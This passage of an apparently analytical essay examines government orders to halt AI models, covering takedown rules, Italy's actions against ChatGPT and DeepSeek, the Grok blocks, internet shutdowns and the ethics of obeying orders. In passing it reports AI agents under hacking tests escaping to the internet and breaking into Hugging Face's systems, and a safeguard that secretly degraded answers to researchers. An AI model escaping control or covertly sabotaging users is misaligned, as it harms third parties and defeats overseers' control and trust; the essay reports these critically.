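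Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours to act on a government or court order, down from 36, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026). The government introduced the shorter deadlines in rules on labelling AI-generated images and videos, but the deadlines apply to all content, as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) explains. In October 2025, JURIST reported that seventeen petitions against the 2021 rules were pending before the Delhi High Court.

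### What copyright notices show about incentives

American copyright law produces similar behaviour without any government order. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can send a website a notice that a user's post infringes its rights. The website is protected from damages for the infringement if it promptly removes the post, but risks losing that protection if it doesn't. It is also generally protected from a claim by the user if it removes the post in good faith. If the user sends a counter-notice, the website restores the post after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

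Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied this system in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests that a public archive had collected over six months, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the sampled requests, the page plainly didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28% or so were of questionable validity, for instance because the use might have been lawful.

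Those figures measure faulty notices, not how many lawful pages were removed. The better evidence of over-compliance comes from the researchers' interviews, in which some companies said they removed material despite doubts about the claim because they didn't want to risk liability. The study is now ten years old. Its notices came from private parties, many of whom used automated systems to send them in bulk, so it doesn't show how accurate government orders are. It does show that a company with a legal right to refuse a demand can still have a strong financial reason to comply.

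### Deadline, penalty and immunity

A simple calculation shows how the legal rules produce this result. Suppose that complying with an order costs a company *L*, and that refusing a valid order brings a penalty *F*, after which the company has to comply anyway. Refusing an invalid order costs nothing. If the company thinks the order is invalid with probability *p*, refusing costs (1 − *p*)(*F* + *L*) on average. This is less than *L*, the cost of complying, only if *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*).

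If removing a post would cost a platform €100 in complaints and lost advertising, and refusing a valid order would bring a €10,000 fine, refusal makes financial sense only when the platform is more than 99% sure that the order is invalid. Few lawyers would be that sure, and the calculation leaves out the user, who bears most of the harm from a wrongful removal.

A larger penalty means a company must be more certain before refusing an order. A rule like India's section 79, which makes a platform liable for the content if it refuses, has the same effect, as does protection from users' lawsuits, which lowers *L*. A short deadline works differently, because it leaves the company too little time to find out whether its suspicion is right. With a high penalty, broad immunity for removal and an hour to decide, a company will tend to carry out orders automatically, even if the law formally gives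 it full discretion.

The calculation is incomplete. Interviewees told FRA that a platform's response also depends on its business model, its relationship with the authorities and its willingness to fight for its users. The EU's 4% fine is for systematic or persistent failure, so refusing a single order would normally cost much less. The Dutch authority had not fined anyone, but people at small companies still seem to worry about fines.

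A fine that makes platforms too obedient could leave an AI developer too ready to resist, because halting a model can be very expensive. If a shutdown would cost as much as the penalty, the developer would gain financially by refusing any order it thought more likely than not to be invalid. A legislature could raise the penalty until resistance was no longer profitable, but that would also make the developer afraid to point out a genuine mistake. The EU regulation sensibly addresses this problem by pausing the deadline while the authority corrects an order that contains a manifest error.

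### Where a model differs from a post

The EU's comply-first rule for posts is workable because mistaken removals are fairly easy to reverse. The platform keeps a copy, and a successful complaint can bring the post back within about five days. The delay can still matter a great deal to a journalist or a protester, but it affects one item at a time.

Halting a model may interrupt thousands of services that other companies have built on it, so a mistaken halt is more like a regional internet shutdown than a deleted post. Restoring the model doesn't undo harms such as a law firm's missed filing deadline. The case for having a court or a second authority review the order before it takes effect is therefore stronger for models than for posts, at least when the danger allows a day's delay.

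Developers also have less excuse than platforms for skipping the checks. X received about 160 Indian government requests a day in the first half of 2025, too many for any company to hold a legal meeting about each one. A developer would probably receive halt orders very rarely, so senior people could read every one.

An order to restrict what an AI model can do is harder to make precise than a takedown order. A takedown order identifies content by its web address, so an employee who has never heard of the dispute can carry it out, but there is no equivalent address for a model's ability to find software flaws.

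## Orders from other governments, and orders meant to punish or silence

Several governments had restricted AI chatbots before the US Commerce Department did. In effect, they closed the whole service to people in their own country until the developer changed something, and none of them tried to switch off just one capability. These orders are few, but they show how a halt works in practice better than takedown law does.

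### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. It relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, the Garante found that OpenAI didn't tell people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on it, gave out inaccurate information about people, and made no attempt to check that users were at least 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it.

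OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate. Even this response involved interpreting the order, because the Garante had told the company to stop processing data, not to close the service. Blocking users also did nothing about the Italians' data that OpenAI had already used to train the model.

The Garante's president signed the order alone, as an urgent measure, and the other board members ratified it nine days later. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer whose comments Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, objected that the order didn't explain why the matter could not wait for the board.

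OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April and then asked it to lift the order. Six days later the board set nine conditions, which appear in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April. It had to publish a notice about its use of data, let people object to that use, correct or erase false information about them, and ask users their age. A plan for stronger age checks and a public information campaign could follow later. The Garante promised to suspend its order once OpenAI had met those seven conditions.

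ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) quotes an OpenAI spokesman telling ANSA that the company had "met or clarified" the Garante's concerns. DW reported that the Garante welcomed better transparency and rights for European users in general, so the Italian order had some effect outside Italy. OpenAI could have appealed to an Italian court within 60 days, but negotiation restored the service in about four weeks.

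DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, responded very differently. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind its chatbot what data they collected and where they kept it. The companies had 20 days to answer but replied the next day. They said they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. The Garante's staff found that the app had gone, but that people in Italy who had already registered could still use the website, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). On 30 January, the authority ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found, among other things, that DeepSeek stored their data in China without the safeguards EU law requires. The restriction was to last until the company had fixed the problems, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante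 imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

DeepSeek apparently never closed its website to Italians, even though an Italian regulator had ordered it to stop handling their data. In December 2025, another regulator, the competition authority AGCM (2025), described the web version as accessible from Italy and recorded that its own staff had chatted with it on 10 December. It was handling a separate complaint that DeepSeek didn't adequately warn users about false answers, and the company promised to add warnings in Italian.

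The Garante had threatened DeepSeek with fines and criminal penalties. But AGCM notes that DeepSeek has no offices outside China and doesn't advertise in Italy, so an Italian court would have had little to seize. OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe, which probably explains its cooperation better than any difference between the two orders.

### The blocks on Grok

In early January 2026, people were using the image tools in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block the chatbot (Nangoy (2026), *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Indonesia Window's *Indonesian government suspends access to Grok App* reported that the communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation for private operators of electronic systems. The ministry also summoned X, the social media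 platform that includes Grok, and ANTARA reported that X had to present concrete technical measures against misuse. Indonesia restored access "conditionally" on 1 February, after X committed in writing to obey Indonesian law (RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026)).

Malaysia's communications regulator first sent notices to X and xAI, on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards against content that might break the country's Communications and Multimedia Act. X's replies mainly described how users could report bad images. The regulator decided this didn't address the risks in Grok's design and restricted access to it on 11 January, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). It lifted the restriction on 23 January, two days after a meeting at which it sought explanations and commitments from X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access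 Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying X had confirmed the new safeguards were in place.

The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and restored it on 21 January, after several agencies had assessed the changes (Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026)). Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reported that the developer had told the cybercrime agency it would remove the image-manipulation tools. The legal basis for the block is less certain. *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*, in the student newspaper FEU Advocate, reported that regulators cited the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009, which the Philippine Congress had repealed in 2022 and replaced with a broader law. Either the newspaper's account is incomplete, or a careful check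 of the order on its face would have raised a question about it.

According to FEU Advocate, xAI said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing worldwide, and that it would limit other features country by country. These changes can't be attributed to the three blocks alone, because other governments were also pressing xAI. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January but left the service running in the meantime.

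All three blocks ended within about three weeks, and the regulators had a fairly clear idea of what would end them. Checking whether the orders were valid on their face would have added little, because governments can also tell local internet providers to block a website. xAI's cooperation mattered more for the repair, because only xAI could make it.

### Whose order binds a global service

A local block is usually enough when the order is meant to protect people in one country. The Garante wanted to protect the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI could largely satisfy it by blocking Italian internet addresses. Some Italians would have got around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, but a privacy order can be effective without a perfect block.

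A local block gives little protection when the danger can come from anywhere. If a model helps attackers break into power stations, blocking it in Italy does not protect Italian power stations from an attacker in Brazil. Only a state with real power over the developer can order a worldwide halt and expect compliance, and for most of the leading hosted models that state is the United States or China.

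Lutnick defined his order by nationality, which made it harder to carry out than one defined by territory. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that location controls can't block a foreign engineer in a San Francisco office. It adds that developers don't ask users for their nationality at registration, and that an American could have passed the model's answers to a foreigner anyway.

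Even inside the EU, a company has to work out which authority may give it orders. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU normally answers to the privacy regulator of that country. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, while Italy's regulator, the Garante, was still investigating ChatGPT. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million that November. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland, and it didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

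ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) notes two exceptions. A national authority keeps its power over purely local cases and may take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. An urgent halt order from the Italian authority could therefore still bind OpenAI in Italy, though an ordinary fine could not. Before the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's subsidiary, any EU country's authority could have acted, so the company might have received several different orders at once.

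Courts have been cautious about national orders with worldwide effect. In 2024, Australia's online safety commissioner told X to remove video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid the video from users in Australia, but the commissioner wanted it removed worldwide because Australians with VPNs could still see it. A federal judge refused to extend a temporary order against X, reasoning that the commissioner's approach would let one country decide what people everywhere else could watch.

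Canada's Supreme Court went the other way in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). It upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, because the company was selling goods online in breach of court orders. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States, and asked the Canadian courts to narrow it. A Canadian judge refused, because although American courts wouldn't make Google remove the results, American law didn't forbid Google to do so.

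That distinction resolves many apparent conflicts between halt orders. If one state orders a model shut down and another only allows it to run, the developer can shut it down without breaking either state's law. There is a real conflict only if the second state requires the service to continue, for instance because a hospital or ministry depends on it. The developer should then try to obey each state within its own territory. If the halt order is worldwide, the developer can ask the issuing authority for an exemption, show each government the other's order where the law allows, and ask a court to decide. If there is no time for that, the developer will almost certainly obey the state that can seize its servers and prosecute its staff.

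The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries worried that Washington could cut off their access to American models may turn to Chinese ones instead.

### The record of internet shutdowns

Governments have long ordered telephone and internet companies to cut off users, and their record is poor. In *Rising repression meets global resistance* (2026), Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. They wrote the report for Access Now, a digital rights group that leads a coalition campaigning against shutdowns. From 2019 to 2025, India had by far the most shutdowns, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026).

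The coalition combines technical measurements of internet traffic with news reports and personal accounts, so it probably misses some shutdowns. Iraq cut off the internet nationwide 36 times during school exams in 2025, and its Kurdistan region had another 16 cuts, but the report counts these as six shutdowns, one for each exam period. The total also includes blocks on single platforms, jammed satellite links and airstrikes on telecommunications equipment, so it is not a count of orders sent to companies.

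Of the shutdowns, 125 happened during armed conflict, 64 during protests and political instability, 12 during elections and 11 during exams, with some overlap. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they gave a reason, it was usually national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. In Togo, after protests over a new constitution, the authorities slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months. Rosson and Anthonio also found 70 shutdowns that coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses.

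An AI developer can't use these figures to estimate what share of halt orders will be abusive, because the coalition opposes every shutdown on principle and so has no category for a justified one. Some security reasons may be partly true. Access Now (2026) lists disruptions in Russia that officials tied to drone threats, and Ukraine was attacking Russia with drones. Cutting off a chatbot would also do less to hide a massacre than cutting off every phone in a city. But the record shows that officials often cite public safety when they want to silence people, and that companies usually carry out the orders. In Tripoli in May 2025, six major carriers cut off service after protests broke out against the Libyan government.

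### Vodafone in Egypt and Telenor in Myanmar

In January 2011, as crowds demanded that President Hosni Mubarak resign, the Egyptian government ordered mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone complied on 28 January. It said that Egyptian law allowed the authorities to issue the order and required the company to obey. It also argued that the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and that restoring service would then have taken much longer. Voice calls returned the next day and internet access on 2 February.

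The authorities then used emergency powers to make the operators send text messages supporting the government. Vodafone publicly called this unacceptable, but the messages had already gone out. In its first report on government demands, published in 2014, the company explained that if it refused a lawful demand, it could lose its licence and its local employees could be imprisoned.

Vodafone's position was defensible if the company was right that the government could have cut the network anyway. Refusing would then have endangered Vodafone's staff without keeping anyone connected. But that reasoning is weaker for a hosted AI model, because a government that can't operate the developer's systems is much less able to shut the model down itself.

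Telenor, a Norwegian company, faced a longer series of demands after Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. The new authorities ordered operators to block Facebook and other sites and to cut mobile internet access. Telenor complied under protest and at first published a list of the orders. Within two weeks it announced that it could no longer publish the list, citing its employees' safety.

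In July 2021, Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar business, whose value it had already written off, to the Lebanese investment company M1 for $105 million. Telenor later explained that the authorities wanted it to activate interception equipment, which would have conflicted with European sanctions and its own values. Reuters reported that the regime had told senior telecommunications executives not to leave the country without permission.

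Leaving Myanmar did not protect Telenor's roughly 18 million customers. The regime approved the sale only after M1 brought in a local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, a group with reported links to the military. The business, including its customers' call records, passed to the new owners in March 2022. More than 470 civil society groups had objected to the sale through a complaint under international guidelines for multinational companies.

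An AI developer without local staff or servers could leave a country with fewer complications by refusing connections from it and keeping users' records abroad. A developer with an office or rented data centre there would be closer to Telenor's position. Either way, users in that country would lose the model, which may be what the government wanted.

### Signs that an order is a pretext

Some features of an order suggest that the stated reason isn't the real one. Officials may keep the order secret, offer no evidence for it, or act against one company while leaving similar ones alone. The order may arrive just before an election or during a dispute with the company. The conditions for lifting it may have little to do with the stated danger. The Togolese restrictions show several of these signs.

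Orders from honest regulators can show some of the same signs. The Garante acted against one company in 2023 and didn't explain the urgency, but it published its findings and set conditions that closely matched them. A regulator usually has to start with one company, and the most prominent service is a natural choice.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic is a mixed case. R Street makes the fullest argument that the order was a pretext. It says that the government stated no rationale, that other public models had similar abilities, and that Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the government. It also notes that the President had just signed an executive order expressly ruling out mandatory licensing of frontier models, and it objects that the order against Anthropic came late on a Friday afternoon.

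The late-Friday timing is weak evidence, because officials had only just received Amazon's warning, and an official who sincerely believed it would also have acted quickly. Secrecy is also weak evidence, because Anthropic was free to announce the letter and did so within hours.

The missing evidence is harder to excuse, because officials could have described the jailbreak in a sentence or two without helping an attacker. Instead, Anthropic had to work out the reason from conversations. Officials thought that no other model was as capable, which partly explains why they chose a single company, but they published no threshold that would have let anyone check this.

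The conditions for the models' return are the best evidence that the security concern was not a pretext. The published terms all concerned security, and none required Anthropic to drop its lawsuit or accept the military uses it had refused. Officials may still have used a real concern to gain wider influence over the company. The Stimson Center similarly observes that export controls can both serve safety and discipline a company.

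The published record doesn't settle what officials intended. It supports criticism of their procedure much more strongly than it supports the claim that they invented the danger.

### When the company abuses the order

A company may also dishonestly call a sound order political because obeying would cost it money. DeepSeek told the Garante that it didn't operate in Italy while its website was serving Italian users, and the Garante disproved the claim by opening the website. Most claims will be harder to check, because a developer knows far more than any regulator about how its model behaves. It can describe a serious flaw as minor and expect to go unchallenged for some time.

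In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) points out that companies' commercial incentives don't always match the public interest, even when the companies have expertise the government lacks. Anthropic had such an incentive in June, when it described the flaw in its newest product as small. Outside experts later supported much of that assessment, but officials had no independent confirmation of it on the afternoon of 12 June.

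A company may also obey too broadly, so that angry customers pressure the government. In February 2021, Facebook removed news from its service in Australia to protest a bill that would have made it pay publishers. It also took down the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities. The government agreed to amend the bill, and Facebook restored the pages within days. The company said it had removed those other pages by mistake. In 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that whistleblowers believed Facebook had removed them deliberately, which the company denied.

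TikTok's shutdown in January 2025 is more ambiguous. A US law barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The outgoing administration said it would leave enforcement to its successor, but TikTok went offline for American users hours before the law took effect. TikTok told them in an on-screen message that President-elect Trump had indicated he would work on a solution. Service returned the next day. TikTok said its suppliers needed a firmer assurance that they would not face penalties. The possible fines were large enough to make that worry plausible, but the outgoing administration had called TikTok's threat to shut down a stunt.

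Reddie remarks in passing that Anthropic's decision to cut off everyone "may also serve a political purpose". The wider shutdown brought Anthropic allies, since American security professionals would have had less reason to write an open letter if they had kept their access. But Reddie offers no evidence that this was the motive, and Anthropic also gave up its American revenue.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June somewhat supports the company's explanation. When he let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, he expressly exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. That exemption would have been unnecessary if Anthropic could easily have separated users by nationality. The letter doesn't prove that the company had no narrower option on 12 June, and nobody outside Anthropic has published a test of that claim.

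A regulator can reduce both kinds of corporate abuse by asking for evidence. A company that calls an order baseless should let independent experts examine the flaw, and one that says it can't comply more narrowly should explain which technical step is missing. A company's refusal would be a warning sign, as is a government's failure to support an order with evidence.

### The Global Network Initiative

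The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the best-known attempt to give companies common rules for such demands. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics, after an outcry over American internet companies' cooperation with Chinese censors. Vodafone and Telenor joined in 2017.

Under GNI's guidelines, a company should ask for government demands in writing, with the legal basis and the name and signature of the responsible official. If the law allows oral demands in an emergency, the company should keep a record of them. It should interpret a demand in the way that least harms free expression and privacy, and ask officials to clarify or narrow one that seems too broad. Where the law permits, it should tell users what has happened. It should also consider going to court, but GNI accepts that a company can't challenge every demand and may choose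 cases by their severity, cost, chance of success and likely wider effect.

Under these rules, a company must consider whether a demand respects human rights, not just whether it is valid on its face. It does not have to review the merits in full, so it can still obey an order it thinks foolish. The rules fit an order to block a chatbot during an election quite well. They would help a developer less with an order about hacking risks, where the dispute is over technical danger rather than speech.

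Outside assessors periodically review each company's policies and a selection of its cases. GNI's board then votes on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time. In the 2018–2019 round, the board found that all eleven companies, including Vodafone and Telenor, met this standard.

A perfect pass rate is hard to interpret. Companies that join are probably more careful than those that don't, and reviewers examine real cases. But companies can withhold information on legal grounds, and they are judged on effort, not on whether users kept their service or privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in 2013 because it no longer trusted what member companies were able to say about secret US surveillance. A business and human rights centre at New York University left in 2016 after arguing for stronger standards.

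Telenor had been a member for four years when the army took over in Myanmar. It followed much of the guidance, publishing the orders and objecting to them, until the authorities made that too dangerous for its staff.

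## Deciding how much judgment to exercise

The Global Network Initiative asks its members to consider whether a government demand respects human rights, while the EU's one-hour rule leaves platforms almost no room for judgment. Many of the arguments about which approach suits AI developers come from older disputes about soldiers, jailers and arms suppliers, and some apply to a halt order much better than others.

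### The case for carrying out orders

Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, so on this view managers shouldn't overrule officials on public safety. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, takes a strong version of this position, warning of "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He was commenting on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses, not on a refusal to switch a model off.

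Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, replied that people can support a public power without accepting every use of it. They can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object if the chief closes them arbitrarily and demands bribes to let people through. Wiblin also argued that a democratic state can't force people to work on projects they oppose. That argument is weaker against a halt order, which only requires the company to stop doing something. Luckey's argument therefore fits halt orders better than the dispute he had in mind, although the possibility that officials will abuse their power is still a problem for it.

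In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, the philosopher David Estlund gives the argument better support. He imagines a jailer who must hold an embezzler for 20 years for stealing $1,000. The jailer is sure that anything beyond five years is indefensible, and could easily let the prisoner escape. Estlund thinks the jailer should enforce the full sentence, because a fair trial produced it and one person's private opinion shouldn't replace the court's. The jailer may have to protest first, but must comply if the court considers the protest and stands by its order.

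Estlund's argument depends heavily on how the authorities reached their decision. The jailer has no duty to hold people whom the government is rounding up for their political views. So anyone who receives an order must still judge the process behind it, even if they don't judge the result. A halt order that a court approved after hearing both sides would easily satisfy Estlund's condition. Lutnick's letter is a doubtful case, because the government had published no standard and Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review.

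Speed is another reason to obey a halt order without much discussion. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when about 1,200 AI agents (models that can use software tools on their own) found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the incident to argue that law needs better ways to stop such systems, and warns that some catastrophes may unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record of the evidence.

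But no government ordered anyone to stop those agents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The incident supports companies acting on their own initiative more than it supports obeying officials without checking their orders. Checking whether an order is valid on its face takes only minutes.

Perez also offers some evidence that people stop dangerous systems too seldom. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 reports that Perez kept, nobody had stopped the system. When a deepfake or a fraud could have been stopped but wasn't, the usual obstacle was that nobody had clear authority to act. But the database collects harms that AI systems cause, so it would rarely include a needless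 shutdown and can't show whether stopping systems too seldom does more damage than stopping them too often.

A developer also loses money when it halts a model. Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein, accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, compared the problem to sport, where "you have to separate the referee from the team players". He thinks the government should have the final say despite its limited technical abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

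Helen Toner agrees about the commercial pressure but told Axios that neither industry nor government should have full control. She wants a technically capable agency, outside audits and legal liability. The profit motive can also make a company too obedient. *Cooperation or Resistance?* points out that most large American technology companies legally exist to earn profits for shareholders, and that this can lead them to help officials as well as resist them. A developer that hopes for a government contract has a financial reason to obey an order it believes is unlawful.

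If every developer judged orders for itself, a cautious company would halt its model while a bolder rival kept a more dangerous one running. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". A uniform duty to comply would remove that disparity, but officials can create another by choosing whom to restrict. Anthropic obeyed promptly, but Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

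The strongest reason for a confident developer to doubt its own judgment is that the government may have secret evidence. Officials might know, for example, that a foreign spy agency is using a model, but be unable to reveal how they know. The developer's own tests can't rule this out. Similarly, in military law, the commander's better knowledge of the situation is among the usual reasons for excusing soldiers who obey unlawful orders, according to *Missing in Action* (Bassok, 2016).

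An official with no evidence can make the same claim. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for controlling AI models. A judge could then examine secret evidence in private, as the surveillance court did in Yahoo's case. That would protect the source without requiring the developer to trust the official or overrule him.

### The case for using judgment

Developers know their systems far better than officials do. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that this matters in only some disputes. Anthropic released Fable with a safeguard that secretly gave worse answers to people researching advanced language models. Users objected, and the company quickly abandoned the safeguard. Ball thinks ordinary politics can handle such a dispute, because nobody needs a technical audit to see that secretly sabotaging a customer's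 work is unfair.

Judging the severity of a jailbreak requires working out what it makes possible, which attackers it would help, and how it compares with other jailbreaks. Ball writes that officials tried to do this in June with little time, little technical background and political prejudices about the company.

This is a good argument for involving experts, but they needn't work for the developer. Ball himself favours independent private bodies that would compete under public supervision. Leahy's objection about referees and players would apply much less to such bodies than to Anthropic's own engineers.

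Officials also make mistakes and abuse their powers. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, argues that when a government knowingly orders a serious injustice, its order creates no duty to obey. When a legitimate government makes an honest mistake, its order does create a duty, but other duties can outweigh it. Estlund gives the order more weight, because even the fairest procedure produces some wrong results and would settle little if people could ignore them. A developer can rarely tell from an order what motivated it. Signs of a pretext may justify suspicion, but they seldom give a company enough certainty to refuse when the order arrives.

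Renzo is especially concerned about people who live outside the authority's jurisdiction. If a court wrongly convicts one of its own citizens, that person arguably has a duty to accept the decision as part of living under the law, but a foreigner has no such duty. One of Renzo's examples is a government that requires its citizens to dispose of toxic waste in a way that harms people in a neighbouring country. Lutnick's order is partly similar, because he directed it at foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American elections.

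The comparison has limits, as Renzo's own reasoning suggests. He accepts that obeying a mistaken order is easier to justify when it doesn't lead to a serious injustice. For most users, losing a chatbot for eighteen days is an inconvenience. It could be much worse for a hospital that relies on the model, but leaving a dangerous model running could also harm people abroad.

Finally, people are responsible for what they do, even under orders. Amodei appealed to this principle when he told the Pentagon that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to its request. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum examines the extreme case of Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. Sanson stayed in his post through the French Revolution and served one faction after another with the same professional detachment. He maintained that deciding who should die was the government's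 job. The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects that defence for some acts, such as executing a person one knows to be innocent, even when a just institution requires them.

Estlund replies that anyone who agrees with McMahan about the executioner must explain why the jailer should still lock up an innocent man. Whoever is right about the executioner, an appeal to conscience is much stronger when someone is refusing to take part. A developer that defies a halt order is still taking part, because it keeps the model running and shares responsibility for what users do with it. Conscience would give the developer a better reason to refuse if the shutdown itself would injure someone, such as a patient whose care depended on the system.

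Anthropic didn't claim a right to veto halt orders either. Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His disagreement with officials in June was about who had assessed the danger and how.

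### A cost comparison

Renzo argues that people should presume an order is binding unless they have good grounds for believing it is a mistake and are sufficiently confident of this. They should examine an order more closely when a mistake is more likely and would do more harm. Simple arithmetic shows what this could mean for a developer choosing between two policies. Under a comply-first policy, the developer switches the model off and then reviews the order, while under a review-first policy, it keeps the model running while it decides whether the order is justified.

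Let the symbols have these meanings, which differ from those in the earlier example about takedown fines:

- *p* is the chance that the order is justified.
- *H* is the hourly harm of leaving a dangerous system on.
- *C* is the hourly harm of a wrongful outage, and *D* is the number of hours it lasts.
- *t* is the number of hours the developer's review takes.
- *q* is the chance that the developer spots a bad order.
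- *e* is the chance that it wrongly refuses a good order, and *L* is the number of additional hours the system then stays on.

Complying first does harm only when the order is bad, so its average cost is (1 − *p*)*CD*. Reviewing first lets a dangerous system run during the review and sometimes for longer, which costs *pH*(*t* + *eL*) on average. It also fails to catch some bad orders, at a further cost of (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*CD*. Reviewing first is therefore better when

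(1 − *p*)*qCD* > *pH*(*t* + *eL*).

The left side is the harm that a review prevents, and the right side is the harm that the delay allows.

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that half of all orders are justified (*p* = 0.5), and that the developer spots 60% of the unjustified ones (*q* = 0.6) but wrongly refuses 10% of the justified ones (*e* = 0.1). A review takes 6 hours, and a wrongful refusal lasts another 72 hours. A wrongful outage costs $1 million an hour and lasts 432 hours, or 18 days. The left side comes to $129.6 million and the right side to 6.6 × *H*, so the two policies break even when *H* is about $19.6 million an hour. If the system would do more harm per hour than that, the developer should comply first.

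Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way.

| Invented assumption | Break-even *H* per hour |
|---|---|
| Starting values | $19.6 million |
| A fast appeal ends a wrongful outage after 168 hours | $7.6 million |
| Nine orders in ten are justified | $2.2 million |
| The developer wrongly refuses half of all good orders | $6.2 million |
| The review takes 1 hour instead of 6 | $31.6 million |

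A fast appeal strengthens the case for complying first. A developer's review is useful only if it prevents a wrongful outage, and it prevents less harm when a court or agency can end that outage within a week. A dangerous system still does just as much damage during the review. A fast court might also overrule wrongful refusals sooner, which would make reviewing first less risky. If it shortened those refusals in the same proportion, to 28 hours, the break-even point would be about $11.5 million, still well below $19.6 million.

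The row on wrongful refusals shows how much the developer's self-interest matters. A company that persuades itself that half of all good orders are mistaken loses most of the advantage its technical knowledge gave it. A government can also strengthen the case for obedience by getting more of its orders right.

However, the formula can't settle a dispute about the facts. With the other starting values unchanged, an official who thinks there is a 90% chance that the order is justified gets a break-even point of $2.2 million an hour. A developer who puts the chance at 10% gets about $177 million an hour, so the two could reach opposite conclusions.

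The model counts harm to everybody but leaves out penalties, and a company whose managers could go to prison will probably obey even when a review would be better for the public. It also treats *p* as fixed, but officials may take less care once they know that developers always obey immediately. Frequent refusals could make officials more careful, or could provoke Congress into writing a harsher law.

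Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the formula. An hourly average equates a death with a large enough number of delayed invoices, and it works only if the damage builds up steadily. A system that escaped its developer's control might do most of its damage in the first hour, or copy itself to machines that nobody could find later. The formula also leaves out loss of trust. After several wrongful outages, a hospital might stop using AI models that would have helped its patients, even if each outage had been short.

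### Manifest illegality in military law

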